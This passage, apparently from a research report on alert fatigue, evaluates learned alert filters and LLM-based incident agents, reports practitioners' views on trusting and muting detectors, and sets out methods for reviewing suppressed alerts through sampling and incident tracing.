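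| Proposed change | Proposals | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a duplicate rule | 194 | 158 | 81% |
| Merge rules about similar alerts | 385 | 111 | 29% |
| Change a threshold | 310 | 76 | 25% |
| Add a time condition | 285 | 30 | 11% |
| All | 1,174 | 375 | 32% |

Engineers rejected two-thirds of the changes that had passed the tests. Removing a duplicate rule is safe because the other rule still raises the alert. But a time condition that silences an alert during a nightly restart also silences it when a real fault occurs at that hour, and a test on nine days of history is unlikely to include such a fault.

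Caution is also reasonable because rule changes last. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of security rules, notes that narrowing a rule is permanent, unlike sorting alerts, and reports that exclusions added this way accumulate.

### What an F1 score leaves open

Yu and colleagues compared the filter with simpler ones on nine days of data from the same four systems. They trained it on the first six days and tested it on the last three, so it could not learn from later events. The last column shows each method's percentages applied to a system with 300,000 alerts a day.

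| Method | Alerts removed | Left of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity label only | 84–85% | 45,000–48,000 |
| Withhold alerts similar to a recent one | 87–88% | 36,000–39,000 |
| Keep one alert from each cluster | 89–91% | 27,000–33,000 |
| AlertGuardian without placeholders | 88–90% | 29,000–36,000 |
| AlertGuardian | 93.8–95.5% | 13,500–18,500 |

Removing 95% of alerts instead of 85% leaves a third as many to read. On the gaming platform, the filter cut 300,000 alerts a day to about 15,000. That is still 625 an hour, three times what a Huawei team can handle, so the filter alone did not reduce the alerts to a number people could review.

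The filter's score for critical alerts on this platform was an F1 of 0.92. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here precision is the share of the alerts left after filtering that are critical, and recall is the share of critical alerts that are kept. Very different filters can have the same F1. The table shows three examples, each of which would let through 15,000 alerts a day.

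| Precision | Recall | Critical alerts withheld a day |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100% | 0 |
| 92% | 92% | 1,200 |
| 100% | 85% | 2,600 |

A team that wants to know what a filter hides should therefore ask for recall separately. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) recommends considering the share of attacks a system dismisses alongside the share of alerts it passes on, because a system that dismissed every alert would create no work but miss every attack. The share of dismissals that are correct is less informative when so many alerts are harmless, since it would be 99% even in the worst row of the table.

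Even recall can mislead, because it counts alerts and not incidents. The gaming platform had 138 incidents in nine days, or about 15 a day. If some 14,000 alerts a day are critical, the average incident sets off more than 900 of them, and withholding 8% of these would do little harm. But the filter could withhold every alert from an incident that set off only five, and recall would fall by less than 0.04 percentage points. *SAIBERSOC* found that irrelevant alerts did the most harm to the detection of quiet problems like this. The number of incidents for which no alert got through is not reported.

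The labels also miss faults that nobody noticed. Yu and colleagues identified critical alerts from engineers' incident reports, so alerts from an unnoticed fault are not labelled critical, and a filter that withholds them gets credit for removing noise. The problem grows once the filter is in use, because engineers are less likely to discover and report a fault whose alerts they never received.

### Did the filter and summaries speed up recovery?

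On the gaming platform, the mean time to recovery fell 87%, from 156 minutes to 21. AlertGuardian plausibly caused some of the drop, since engineers who receive a correct cause within minutes don't have to search for it, but its share is hard to determine.

Company-X introduced the filter in February 2024. The summaries and rule changes came later, and had been piloted on this platform for just over three months by the time of the report. Yu and colleagues credit the shorter recovery to the summaries, but they give no figure for the period when only the filter was running. If the 156 minutes date from before the filter, the two measurements are more than a year apart, with other changes to the software and staff in between.

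There was also no control group, although Company-X had more than 200 systems. If a similar platform without AlertGuardian had improved from 150 minutes to 90 over the same period, about 60 of the 135 minutes saved with AlertGuardian would probably have been saved anyway. Subtracting the comparison group's change in this way is called difference-in-differences. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) applied this method to security teams that adopted Microsoft's AI assistant. Adoption was associated with a 30% shorter time to resolution, but the researchers warned that unobserved differences prevented a causal conclusion.

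An average can also improve because the mix of incidents has changed. If ten incidents still took 156 minutes each, but the new system led engineers to record 30 small ones that took five minutes each, the average would fall to 43 minutes even though no repair was faster.

### Agents that investigate before an engineer does

An investigating agent starts when an alert fires and delivers a diagnosis with the alert. At Adobe, one agent built on the language model GPT-4o collects logs, a second plans the investigation and runs checks, and a third reviews the conclusion. If the third agent has not accepted the conclusion after five rounds, the system sends its best guess and marks it as uncertain.

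*Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that inspect new releases, check services regularly and diagnose alerts for the shopping search engine of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes an older approach at Meta, where more than 300 teams have written their investigation steps as ordinary programs that start automatically when an alert fires.

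| System | Compared with | Change in time | Right cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe's agents | Similar earlier alerts | 18.4 to 2.3 minutes to a diagnosis | 88% (engineers 82%) |
| Kuaishou's agents | The month before | Recovery time more than halved | 80% |
| Meta's programs | Incidents without them, same period | Recovery time down 20% | Not given |

Adobe's result covers 250 alerts over twelve weeks. If both percentages come from 250 alerts, the gain in accuracy is just within the range that chance could produce. The gain in speed is too large to be chance, but the measured time ends when the agent posts its summary, before an engineer has read or checked it. The survey of security alert screening proposes a fairer ratio, which divides the manual time by the sum of the agent's time, the time to verify its answer, the time to switch tasks and the time for any remaining work. If the last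 three took eight minutes in total, Adobe's speed-up would be 18.4 / 10.3, or 1.8 times instead of eight.

At Kuaishou, the number of alerts fell by 75% and the share that needed no action fell from 80% to 15%. For every 100 alerts before the change, 20 needed action. Afterwards there were 25 alerts, of which about 21 needed action. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop in volume to stopping bad releases and repairing problems early. But if the agents had prevented many faults, the number of alerts that needed action should also have fallen, and it didn't. The agents may mainly have removed alerts that nobody needed, which would still be useful. One agent withholds alerts that it classifies as needing no action, and these figures would not include any that it withheld by mistake.

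The evidence on operators' feedback is better, because Liu and colleagues ran versions of the same system with and without feedback at the same time for 13 days. Both started with an accuracy of 75% to 80%. The version that received engineers' corrections stayed at about 80% or higher, while the other fell to about 32%. The experiment doesn't show how much work the corrections took, but the rapid decline suggests that a team would need to keep correcting an agent like this after installing it.

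An offline test of the same agents had a reported pass rate of 99% on 104 past events. The agents passed an event if any of up to five attempts gave a correct diagnosis, and engineers then corrected the agents on the events that still failed. On the first attempt, the agents correctly diagnosed 82 of the 104 events (79%). The first-attempt rate is closer to what an on-call engineer would experience, since the engineer wouldn't know which of five answers was correct.

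Meta's reported improvements varied with the type of comparison. When Somani and colleagues compared incidents from the same period, recovery took 20% less time with the programs. When they compared eight teams with their own past, the reported improvements ranged from 7% to 84%. Seven of the eight exceeded 50%, although the hours given for one of those seven imply only 36%. These teams had written many programs, so they may have gained more. But teams also tend to adopt a tool after an unusually bad period, and their average would then improve even if the tool did nothing. One team's mean recovery time before adoption was 772 hours, about a month.

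The 20% isn't a reliable estimate either, because engineers can use a program only for the kinds of problem someone has foreseen, and those are probably quicker to solve.

### A randomised trial with planted mistakes

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that judges emails reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the top. The remaining 59 saw the emails in that same order but were not told about the agent.

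Bono calculated that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent when they read only the emails it flagged. About 83% of the gain came from the shorter list and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. The calculation assumes that the agent is always right, as it was on the original emails. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the ratio was 3.1.

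Because the agent had made no mistakes, Bono planted two in each analyst's list: a malicious email marked "not malicious" and a harmless one marked "malicious".

| Email and the agent's verdict | Right answers with the agent | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |

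The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. A "not malicious" verdict made analysts much better at dismissing harmless emails but much worse at catching malicious ones the agent had missed. When the agent wrongly labelled an email "malicious", analysts did not make the same mistake significantly more often than the unaided control group.

Bono concludes that analysts should not see the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who saw them still caught 54% of the agent's planted misses. Suppose the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails. Analysts who read only flagged emails would confirm 88% of those 80, or about 70. If they also read the cleared emails, they would find about 11 more. For a cloud team, the choice depends on how many harmless alerts someone would have to read to find the real ones the agent cleared,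 and how much damage each of those would do.

The trial measured one session on a survey website, with pay for speed and accuracy. Its author works for the company that sells the agent. Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the 54% and 83% come from 56 and 52 answers, respectively. The trial also gives little evidence about months of use, in which analysts might learn where the agent goes wrong or stop checking it.

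### How much of the evidence comes from live use

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* classified 87 core studies published since 2015, and only nine of them used data from real security operations. Six of those nine were peer-reviewed tests of a system, two were company or preprint studies, and one only measured the alerts. Of the rest, 65 relied mainly on public benchmarks and 13 on simulations or other limited evidence.

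Five of the 11 studies on filtering used real operations data, compared with two of the 20 on language models. One of those two counted the questions analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months, which shows that they used it but not whether its answers were right. None of the 30 studies on grouping alerts and reconstructing attacks had evidence from live operations.

Almost all the studies also tested their system in only one environment, and very few reported a negative result like the failed ranking in *CT0*. The average published improvement is therefore probably larger than a new user should expect.

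## What operators say about trusting, muting and abandoning detectors

Logs can show that a team muted a detector but not why, so the reasons have to come from the team. Analysts in security operations centres, who sort alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, have explained their reasons in detail. In conference talks and company articles, reliability engineers have also described how they decide what to trust.

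### Two meanings of "false positive"

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners online and interviewed 21 for about an hour each. The interviewees worked in seven operations centres, five of them in the UK. The title comes from one analyst, who estimated that 99% of the alarms were false positives but said the team still had to look at them. In the survey, one respondent put the share of real threats at one in 100 and another at 50 in 200.

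The interviewees used "false positive" for two things. One is a false alarm, in which nothing relevant to security has happened. The other, which one interviewee called a benign trigger, is a correct match on behaviour that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, one rule correctly reported outdated versions of Java, but many companies keep such versions on purpose. A benign trigger is the security equivalent of a harmless anomaly in a cloud service.

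Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers make up most of the 99%. Their evidence is thin, because the person who described benign triggers as very common worked at a different company from the person who said 99%, and nobody counted. Later measurements support this conclusion. Yang (2024) analysed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre, and *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) cites this research as evidence that most alarms are benign triggers, such as a scheduled scan for weaknesses.

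The double meaning of "false positive" may also explain why two studies disagree. Practitioners interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a significant problem, but 14 of the 20 respondents to the 2022 survey said their tools often produced them. An analyst who counts only false alarms as false positives could report very few and still spend the whole day closing harmless alerts.

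Vendors' surveys are less useful. According to Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, Vectra surveyed hundreds of security professionals, who blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats. But Vectra sells threat detection, so it benefits if people are unhappy with their current tools.

When the 2022 study was done, few security teams used machine learning, and only two of the 20 survey respondents did. Interviewees' reasons included doubts about vendors' products, a lack of past data for training and the lack of any body that could certify a model for government networks. One expected many false alarms because people don't behave the same way every day. With so few users, these are mostly reasons for never installing a learned detector, not for abandoning one.

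### From false alarms to missed attacks

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts who used language models at work, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The practitioners' main fear was that a language model would dismiss a real attack and nobody would check.

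A manager described how people could gradually stop reviewing a model's output. They use a model in everyday life and find that it works, so they start using it for security. One day they skip the review because it is easier, and then they skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to that. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's answers. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, inexperience, and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. Some thought that sharing a decision with software made people feel less responsible for it.

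Bono's randomised trial supports this fear. Analysts were more likely to miss a malicious email if an agent had wrongly cleared it.

It is less certain that practitioners now worry less about false alarms. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all of the interviews, but the researchers had supplied the list of risks, and false alarms were not on it. The other four risks were invented information, bias, declining performance over time and data leaks. The studies from 2022 and 2026 also asked different people about different tools. A team that uses a detector to raise alarms and a model to dismiss them has reason to worry about both the work the detector creates and the attacks the model can hide.

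Most of the interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would make misses less likely but bring back some of the work the models were supposed to remove.

Many were willing to adopt the models despite their concerns because they felt pressure from competitors and believed defenders had to keep up with attackers. One engineer said there was "no turning back now". Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly expect AI-written code to outpace manual operations in reliability work at Google. A team under such pressure may keep a tool it doesn't trust.

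### Tools that analysts helped to build

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, followed a team that at first rejected a tool and later used it regularly. Two doctoral students worked remotely as members of a multinational company's security team. The paper gives the study's length as six months, but its ethics statement dates the research to July to November 2025. The 18 participants included the director of the operations centre and the company's head of information security.

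The students attended meetings and did some of the analysts' work. They then built three tools around language models and combined them in one platform. A query builder writes searches for the team's log database. An asset-discovery tool looks for machines that have stopped reporting to the security software. A root-cause tool turns the records of an incident into a structured report and must write "Not available in provided data" where information is missing.

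Analysts disliked the first query builder. The students had taken nearly all of its examples from the security vendor's website, so its queries were often generic, and some contained invented values. To give it the details of an alert, analysts had to type them into the prompt, which they did not want to do.

The students added a separate box for pasting in logs and supplemented the generic examples with searches from the analysts' own investigations. Collecting these searches was slow because the analysts were busy, and they contributed only after the director instructed them to. After these changes, analysts said they used the tool more often and found it less disruptive.

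The analysts' explanations were mostly practical. A new recruit regularly started investigations with the root-cause tool because it saved time. Another analyst preferred the query builder to the vendor's version, and had never before seen outsiders work with the team to build tools that met its needs. The students showed their progress every week or two, so people could see what had become of their suggestions. The platform's model was small and ran on part of one graphics processor, which suggests that a good fit with the work mattered more than having the most capable model.

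But other things favoured adoption. For confidentiality reasons, analysts could not put alerts into ChatGPT, so a tool that ran inside the company had little competition. A well-connected employee vouched for the students, and mentioning this person was enough to get approvals. The study covered one team and had no comparison group, so it can't separate these influences from the effect of building the tools together.

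Hahn and colleagues describe the adoption as sustained, but their evidence is observations and comments. In a follow-up discussion, one analyst said, "I don't use this tool everyday, but when I need it, I use it." The root-cause tool logged its use, but the paper gives no usage counts.

The asset discovery tool needed automatic access to company data, but the students did not get approval for this from the company's AI governance team. Analysts kept using the tool manually, with less benefit. A team could drop a good detector for similar reasons, even if nobody complained about its accuracy.

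These tools also differ from anomaly detectors in that they run only when an analyst uses them. Getting people to adopt a detector is probably harder, because a poor one can wake them every night, while a poor query builder wastes a few minutes when someone tries it.

### Reliability engineers on language models in incidents

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk, Alex Palcuie describes using the language model Claude to keep Claude itself running. Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and previously did similar work at Google. Since January he had been turning to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards, but he said it could not take over on-call duty.

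Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. When server errors rose on New Year's Eve, he asked it to investigate. Claude traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images, then looked at who was triggering it. About 200 accounts had started sending requests with exactly 22 images each, at roughly the same time. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts with similar email addresses, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

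Claude was much worse at working out causes. A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so it doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. If the servers lose this cache, they must process many prompts again from the beginning. Palcuie's graphs then show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and recommended adding servers, when the cause was the lost cache.

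Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions fixed it for this kind of incident, but he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with cause in other kinds. He also thought a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation. Newer models may make this mistake less often, and Palcuie expected them to improve.

Engineers can test whether a suspected change caused an incident by undoing it. When Palcuie asks Claude what changed shortly before an incident, it may say it has found the root cause when it has only found three candidates. If one of them is a release that is easy to reverse, engineers can reverse it and see whether the errors stop. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a case of this kind. One night, a colleague told the on-call engineer that about 44 tests on a new service were not running, and Claude found that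 they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. Engineers can check that explanation by turning the feature off. A theory about a lost cache is harder to test this way because they can't restore the cache as easily.

Both accounts come from employees of the company that sells Claude, and the second appeared on its product blog. Palcuie's admission that Claude can't run on-call duty is more persuasive than the success stories because it doesn't help sell the product. Neither account gives the number of investigations in which Claude helped or misled people.

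Other practitioners disagree about how much work to hand over to AI. *DevOps Modernization* (2026), one participant's summary of a panel with speakers from Netflix, HRS Group and Harness, recommends first using AI to help people decide faster, and only later letting it make repairs. Venkat Ramakrishnan of NeuBird AI takes the opposite position in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026). His company's new product puts an agent in charge of an incident and calls in people when their judgement is needed. Ramakrishnan says that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up, and that one used a chat channel with 900 people to sort incidents. Companies that buy such a product probably have more trouble with alerts than most.

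Agents that handle alerts could also weaken the incentive to fix what causes them. Palcuie points out that engineers who carry the pager repair recurring faults because they don't want to be woken again. If an agent takes the pages, a badly set rule may not bother anyone enough to repair it. Junior engineers would also get less practice on easy incidents, which might leave them unprepared for a hard one that the agent can't solve. An analyst in the study by Thurner and colleagues had the same worry and compared the loss of practice to people losing the ability to read a paper map.

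### Reasons for keeping, muting or dropping a detector

The most widespread complaint is missing context. One security analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden flood of unusual network traffic. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling the analyst's team or the networking team at the next desks. A manager in the 2026 interviews said a language model kept flagging nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Hahn's analysts found the vendor's query builder limited because it had no access to important company logs. Palcuie and the *DevOps Modernization* panel describe similar problems in reliability work. About half of the practitioners in the 2026 interviews blamed inadequate context for the models' errors, and some said their own organisations had failed to supply the right data.

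Operators also repeatedly mention false alerts and poor early results. Analysts in the 2022 study said nobody had time to review a rule that fired constantly. But they couldn't always switch such a rule off. One customer sold a type of folding table called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command. Turning off the rule would have left the customer exposed to real attacks. Engineers at Meta and the Swedish ticketing company also gave up on alerts that fired too often. None of these accounts shows whether a false alert in the first week does more damage than one in the second year.

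People also distrust alarms that come without a reason. One interviewee in 2022 highly respected alarms that combined evidence from several sources, but had little respect for commercial detectors that hid their logic. Another said that analysts took no action when a description was too vague to establish whether an attack had happened. Practitioners in 2026 still wanted reasons and sources, but some warned that a language model's output can cite unreliable sources or make a wrong answer convincing.

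Fear of blame can keep a noisy detector running. One engineer in the 2022 study said most analysts were afraid of not reporting an alarm to a customer, so they reported many to be safe. A security chief in 2026 asked who would be responsible if a model's mistake let attackers encrypt a customer's data, and expected the customer to demand accountability. Teams with this fear may leave a detector on, even if they have stopped reading most of its alerts, because nobody wants to be the person who turned it off.

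Operators may also keep the alerts but refuse to let the software act on them. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from Target, a US retailer. A newly installed tool detected the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Target's staff had switched off the function that would have deleted the malicious file automatically.

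The lack of a clear owner has less support from interviews, and it covers three different problems. A rule can lack a maintainer. Security analysts said that colleagues wrote some rules in a hurry to catch a new threat and never had time to review them. A fault can lack a team that accepts it. Ramakrishnan describes engineers on incident calls who try to prove that their own system is not at fault instead of finding the cause. An alert can also lack a recipient, as at the ticketing company, where alerts went to a shared channel and were addressed to nobody.

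There is even less evidence that people drop detectors because their feedback has no visible effect. Hahn's analysts became more receptive when the tools changed in response to their comments, and Palcuie was frustrated at correcting the same error repeatedly. But he kept using Claude, and no analyst quoted in these studies reports abandoning a detector for this reason. The lack of visible effect could still plausibly explain why engineers might stop pressing feedback buttons.

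### Where security work differs from reliability work

Security analysts have more reason than reliability engineers to fear a missed alert, because an attacker tries to stay hidden and may remain in a network for months. A reliability engineer who mutes the wrong alert will often find out when users complain about the outage. In the 2022 survey, nine of the 20 security respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that their tools often missed attacks, perhaps because they had no good way of knowing.

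Many security analysts also have less power than cloud engineers to fix what they find. Five of the seven centres in the 2022 study monitored other organisations' networks, and one analyst said the team could only notify customers. Some analysts could not see a customer's network diagrams because the diagrams were classified. Cloud engineers often work on the service that raised the alert and can change its code or the alert rule. They should therefore find it easier to supply missing context and fix noisy rules, provided the alert reaches the right people.

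In both security and cloud operations, some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. One security analyst was not very worried about software locking an account by accident, since an administrator could unlock it the next day. Another considered automatic responses too risky. In cloud operations, undoing a release is usually safer than moving all traffic to another data centre. The two fields also overlap. A reliability alert about errors at Anthropic on New Year's Eve led to the discovery of fraud.

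### Stated trust and actual use

People's stated trust in a tool may not match how they use it. All but one of the 25 practitioners in the 2026 interviews distrusted the companies that provide language models, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud models in their security work, so at least 18 used a service from an industry they distrusted. Laboratory participants have also followed an aid's advice while rating their trust in it lower than their confidence in themselves.

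People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own decisions. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 full-time analysts six cases based on real alarms from their own operations centre, and asked them to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. The analysts were right in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain correctly. Some analysts complained of missing information although they had all the necessary tools. When engineers say that an alert lacks context, the information may be available but too hard to find.

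The study tested people's explanations of alarms, and people may be better at explaining why they muted a channel. But a team that muted a channel two years ago may remember the worst week and forget that it had gradually lost interest before then.

The choice of interviewees affects the answers too. Managers helped recruit the analysts in the 2022 study, and some organisations asked to see the survey questions first. Thurner and colleagues turned away three volunteers who had never used a language model. That was sensible for a study of people's experience, but it left out those who had avoided the technology. Hahn and colleagues studied a team while building tools for it. A team that switched off a detector after a month has no current users for researchers to recruit, and the engineers who found it most irritating may have changed jobs.

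## Periodic review of flagged anomalies and of human actions

A periodic review is meant to catch mistakes that a team might otherwise never discover after it mutes a channel or lets a model close its alerts.

### Why judging each alert on arrival falls short

An on-call engineer usually judges an alert with the previous ones in mind. Google gives the example of an alert that pages for the fourth time in a week, after an outside system caused the first three pages. The engineer is strongly tempted to blame the same system again without checking. That explanation may have been right all three times, which makes it easy to accept when it is wrong. A reviewer who compares all four pages during working hours at the end of the week has a better chance of noticing a difference.

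Engineers can't judge alerts they never receive, and some monitoring products withhold alerts automatically, in addition to those that teams mute or filter themselves. *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026), a guide from the monitoring vendor Dynatrace, explains that the company's software can automatically mute anomalies that recur very regularly. The guide recommends repairing chronic faults instead of silencing them, but engineers get fewer reminders to repair a fault once the software has muted it.

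### Four groups to review

A review can sort events by whether an alert reached a person and whether anyone acted.

| Group | What it teaches about the detector | What it teaches about the people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and acted on | Which alerts lead to useful work | Whether the action was needed, and whether it is always the same |
| Flagged and dismissed | Which rules send false or harmless alerts | Whether anyone dismissed a real fault, and why |
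| Not flagged but acted on | Which problems have no working alert | What engineers notice that the detector doesn't |
| Neither flagged nor acted on, but later found in an incident | Which faults the detector missed or a filter withheld | Which signs people overlooked or had no way to see |

"Flagged" here means that someone received the alert, so suppressed alerts do not count. The team should still record whether the detector produced no alert or a filter suppressed one, because the fixes differ.

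An alert isn't necessarily useful just because engineers acted on it. If they respond to the same alert with the same restart every time, software could do the restart. Google calls such routine responses a red flag. In Gmail's early days, its reliability engineers built a tool to nudge a faulty scheduler, then debated whether to automate the whole response. Some feared that a workaround would delay the real repair. A review can settle this kind of question by counting how often the routine occurs.

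A second engineer should judge a sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the first engineer's verdict. Disagreement doesn't prove that the first engineer was wrong, since qualified plant operators also disagreed widely about which alarms needed action. But if engineers regularly disagree about alerts from the same rule, those alerts probably lack the information needed to judge them.

The third group includes problems that engineers prevent so reliably that nobody thinks to set up an alert for them. Suppose one engineer restarts a slow server every Monday. The service looks healthy until that engineer goes on holiday. The restarts appear in the server's records but not in the alert log, so reviewers need to check both.

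Most moments belong to none of the four groups, because the detector sent no alert, nobody acted and no incident followed. A few may still contain an unnoticed fault, which a team can look for only by sampling.

### Who attends, how often and with what authority

Google's weekly production meeting is the closest published precedent. *Communication and Collaboration in SRE* describes a reliability team spending 30 to 60 minutes on the state of its services. The team discusses whether each page should have fired the way it did, or at all, and then turns to problems that should have paged someone but didn't. The whole reliability team must attend, and the service's developers should attend too. The default agenda has no item for alerts that a filter withheld, so a team with a learned filter would have to add one.

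A team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its review in much the same way. According to *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (6)*, a manager's account of the service that stores customers' encryption keys, the team first discusses the events that paged the primary on-call engineer. The secondary on-call engineer then presents anomalies that didn't page anyone.

AWS also reviews operations across the company. AWS's *The Wheel* describes a two-hour weekly meeting attended by senior leaders, the general managers of all services and many engineers. Most of its 15-minute slots go to teams chosen at random, originally with a handmade wheel of fortune. With eight slots a week and more than 100 services, each service is chosen on average no more than once every 12 weeks. The random choice is meant to make every team prepare every week.

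According to the manager, teams hold their own reviews first to avoid humiliation in the large meeting. Fear of humiliation may make teams prepare well, but it also gives engineers a reason to keep quiet about a dismissed alert. Google's written incident reviews focus on events instead of blaming people, which suits the second and fourth groups better.

The people conducting a review also need the authority to delete a rule, move a threshold, end a mute, send alerts to another team and get someone to repair the service. Some changes need managers to be involved. Bigtable, a Google database service, once sent so many alerts that engineers often missed problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its performance target and switched off email alerts, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults. An engineer on shift could hardly have made that decision alone. Google also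 reports the number of incidents per shift to management every quarter.

New alerts deserve the same scrutiny as existing ones. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter of its workbook for reliability engineers, describes a process in which anyone may propose a paging alert, but the whole team reviews it. The alert first runs for about a week in a test mode, such as emailing its author. The team uses the number of test alerts to predict how much of its pager budget (the number of incidents it accepts per shift) the new alert would use, then approves or rejects it. The chapter also recommends tracking pager load as a 21-day average, long enough to smooth out one bad night.

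Reviewers can check rules less often than individual alerts. Dynatrace suggests a quarterly check for detectors that fire several times a week without follow-up, detectors that have not fired for months, and detectors for services that no longer exist. As a guideline, a detector should be in an alert state for no more than 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. Dynatrace expects a well-configured alert on a healthy service to fire once or twice a month. Even that rate adds up across a large fleet, so reviewers should look at the total number of alerts as well as at each rule.

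Long silence is a weak reason to delete an alert rule. Google considers removing configuration that teams use less than once a quarter, but an alert for a rare disaster should go years without firing. Before deleting such an alert, a team can simulate the fault to check whether the alert still works.

A common standard makes alerts easier to compare. Płonka (2026), in *Fueling the AI SRE*, describes one at monday.com, a work-management software company with more than 600 services. Its teams had set up their own alerts in ten monitoring tools, and one team might set its processor-use threshold at 70% and another at 95%. The company now offers shared alert templates and makes some alerts mandatory. Płonka also expects AI agents to diagnose incidents better if the same alert means the same thing everywhere.

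The accounts from Google and AWS don't measure whether their meetings reduced false alerts, missed faults or recovery times. The closest thing to a result in Google's workbook comes from Evernote, a note-taking company that reviews its on-call burden at a monthly meeting open to all staff. Evernote reports that its engineers sleep more and that it recovers from faults faster, but gives no figures. It credits the extra sleep to alerts based on harm to users, and the faster recovery to Google's engineers also receiving its most serious pages. The monthly meeting may have helped, but nobody tested it separately.

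### How many suppressed alerts to check

Suppose a filter suppresses 10,000 alerts a day. A reviewer checks 50 of them at random and finds no real problem. If a share *p* of the suppressed alerts were real, the probability of drawing 50 harmless ones would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

or about 580 alerts a day. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of clean checks. It gives 3/50 = 6%, or 600 a day.

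Finding no real alerts in 50 checks doesn't rule out that the filter hides several hundred a day, though it may well hide none. To rule out more than 10 a day, or 0.1%, the reviewer needs to find none in about 3/0.001 = 3,000 checks. At two minutes each, those checks take 100 hours of work, spread over 60 days at 50 checks a day, by which time the team may have changed the filter.

Even ten wrongly hidden alerts a day may be too many. The detector that watches 1,000 series had only two real faults a day to find, so a filter could hide an alert about each of them and still pass this test. Ruling out more than one wrongly hidden alert a day would take about 30,000 checks that find none.

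These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every real problem. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of malicious emails unaided but only 54% of those an agent had wrongly cleared. If reviewers of suppressed alerts performed the same way, the 3,000 checks would rise to about 3,600 with the filter's verdict hidden and about 5,600 with it shown. Hiding the verdict would save about a third of the work.

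### Checking more alerts near the threshold

A team can find more real problems with the same 50 checks by concentrating on alerts that score just below the filter's threshold. In an invented example, 500 of the 10,000 suppressed alerts are in this group, including 25 of the day's 30 real ones. Fifty random checks would find an average of 0.15 real alerts a day, or about one a week, while 50 checks near the threshold would find an average of 2.5 a day.

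But a reviewer who checks only alerts near the threshold learns nothing about the other 9,500. As a compromise, the reviewer can check 40 alerts near the threshold and ten from the rest. Each real alert found near the threshold then represents 500/40 = 12.5 alerts, and each one found elsewhere represents 9,500/10 = 950. Without these weights, the team would badly misjudge how many real alerts the filter hides. Ten checks are too few to set a useful upper limit on the number of real alerts far from the threshold, since there could still be about 2,500 even if all ten checks find none. These checks are mainly useful for exposing a gross failure, such as a filter that withholds everything from one data centre.

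Mutes and fixed rules have no scores, so the reviewer can't select alerts near a threshold but can check a few from every rule. In a random sample, a noisy rule that accounts for 9,000 of the 10,000 alerts would take up most of the sample. Like operators' marks, both methods miss faults for which the detector raised no alert.

### Working back from incidents

The other remedy starts from known faults. After each incident, someone lists all the alerts that fired beforehand for the affected service and its dependencies, including suppressed and dismissed ones. If there were none, the team needs a new measurement or a better detector. If a filter withheld one, the team should examine the filter. If an engineer dismissed one, the team should find out what the alert looked like at the time and whether it included a reason and instructions.

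Tracing each incident back to its alerts takes far fewer checks than random sampling. A team with 20 incidents a month has only 20 cases to trace, all involving faults that mattered. If a filter had withheld the only warning of four of these incidents, the team would find out within a month, while 50 random checks a day could easily miss all four.

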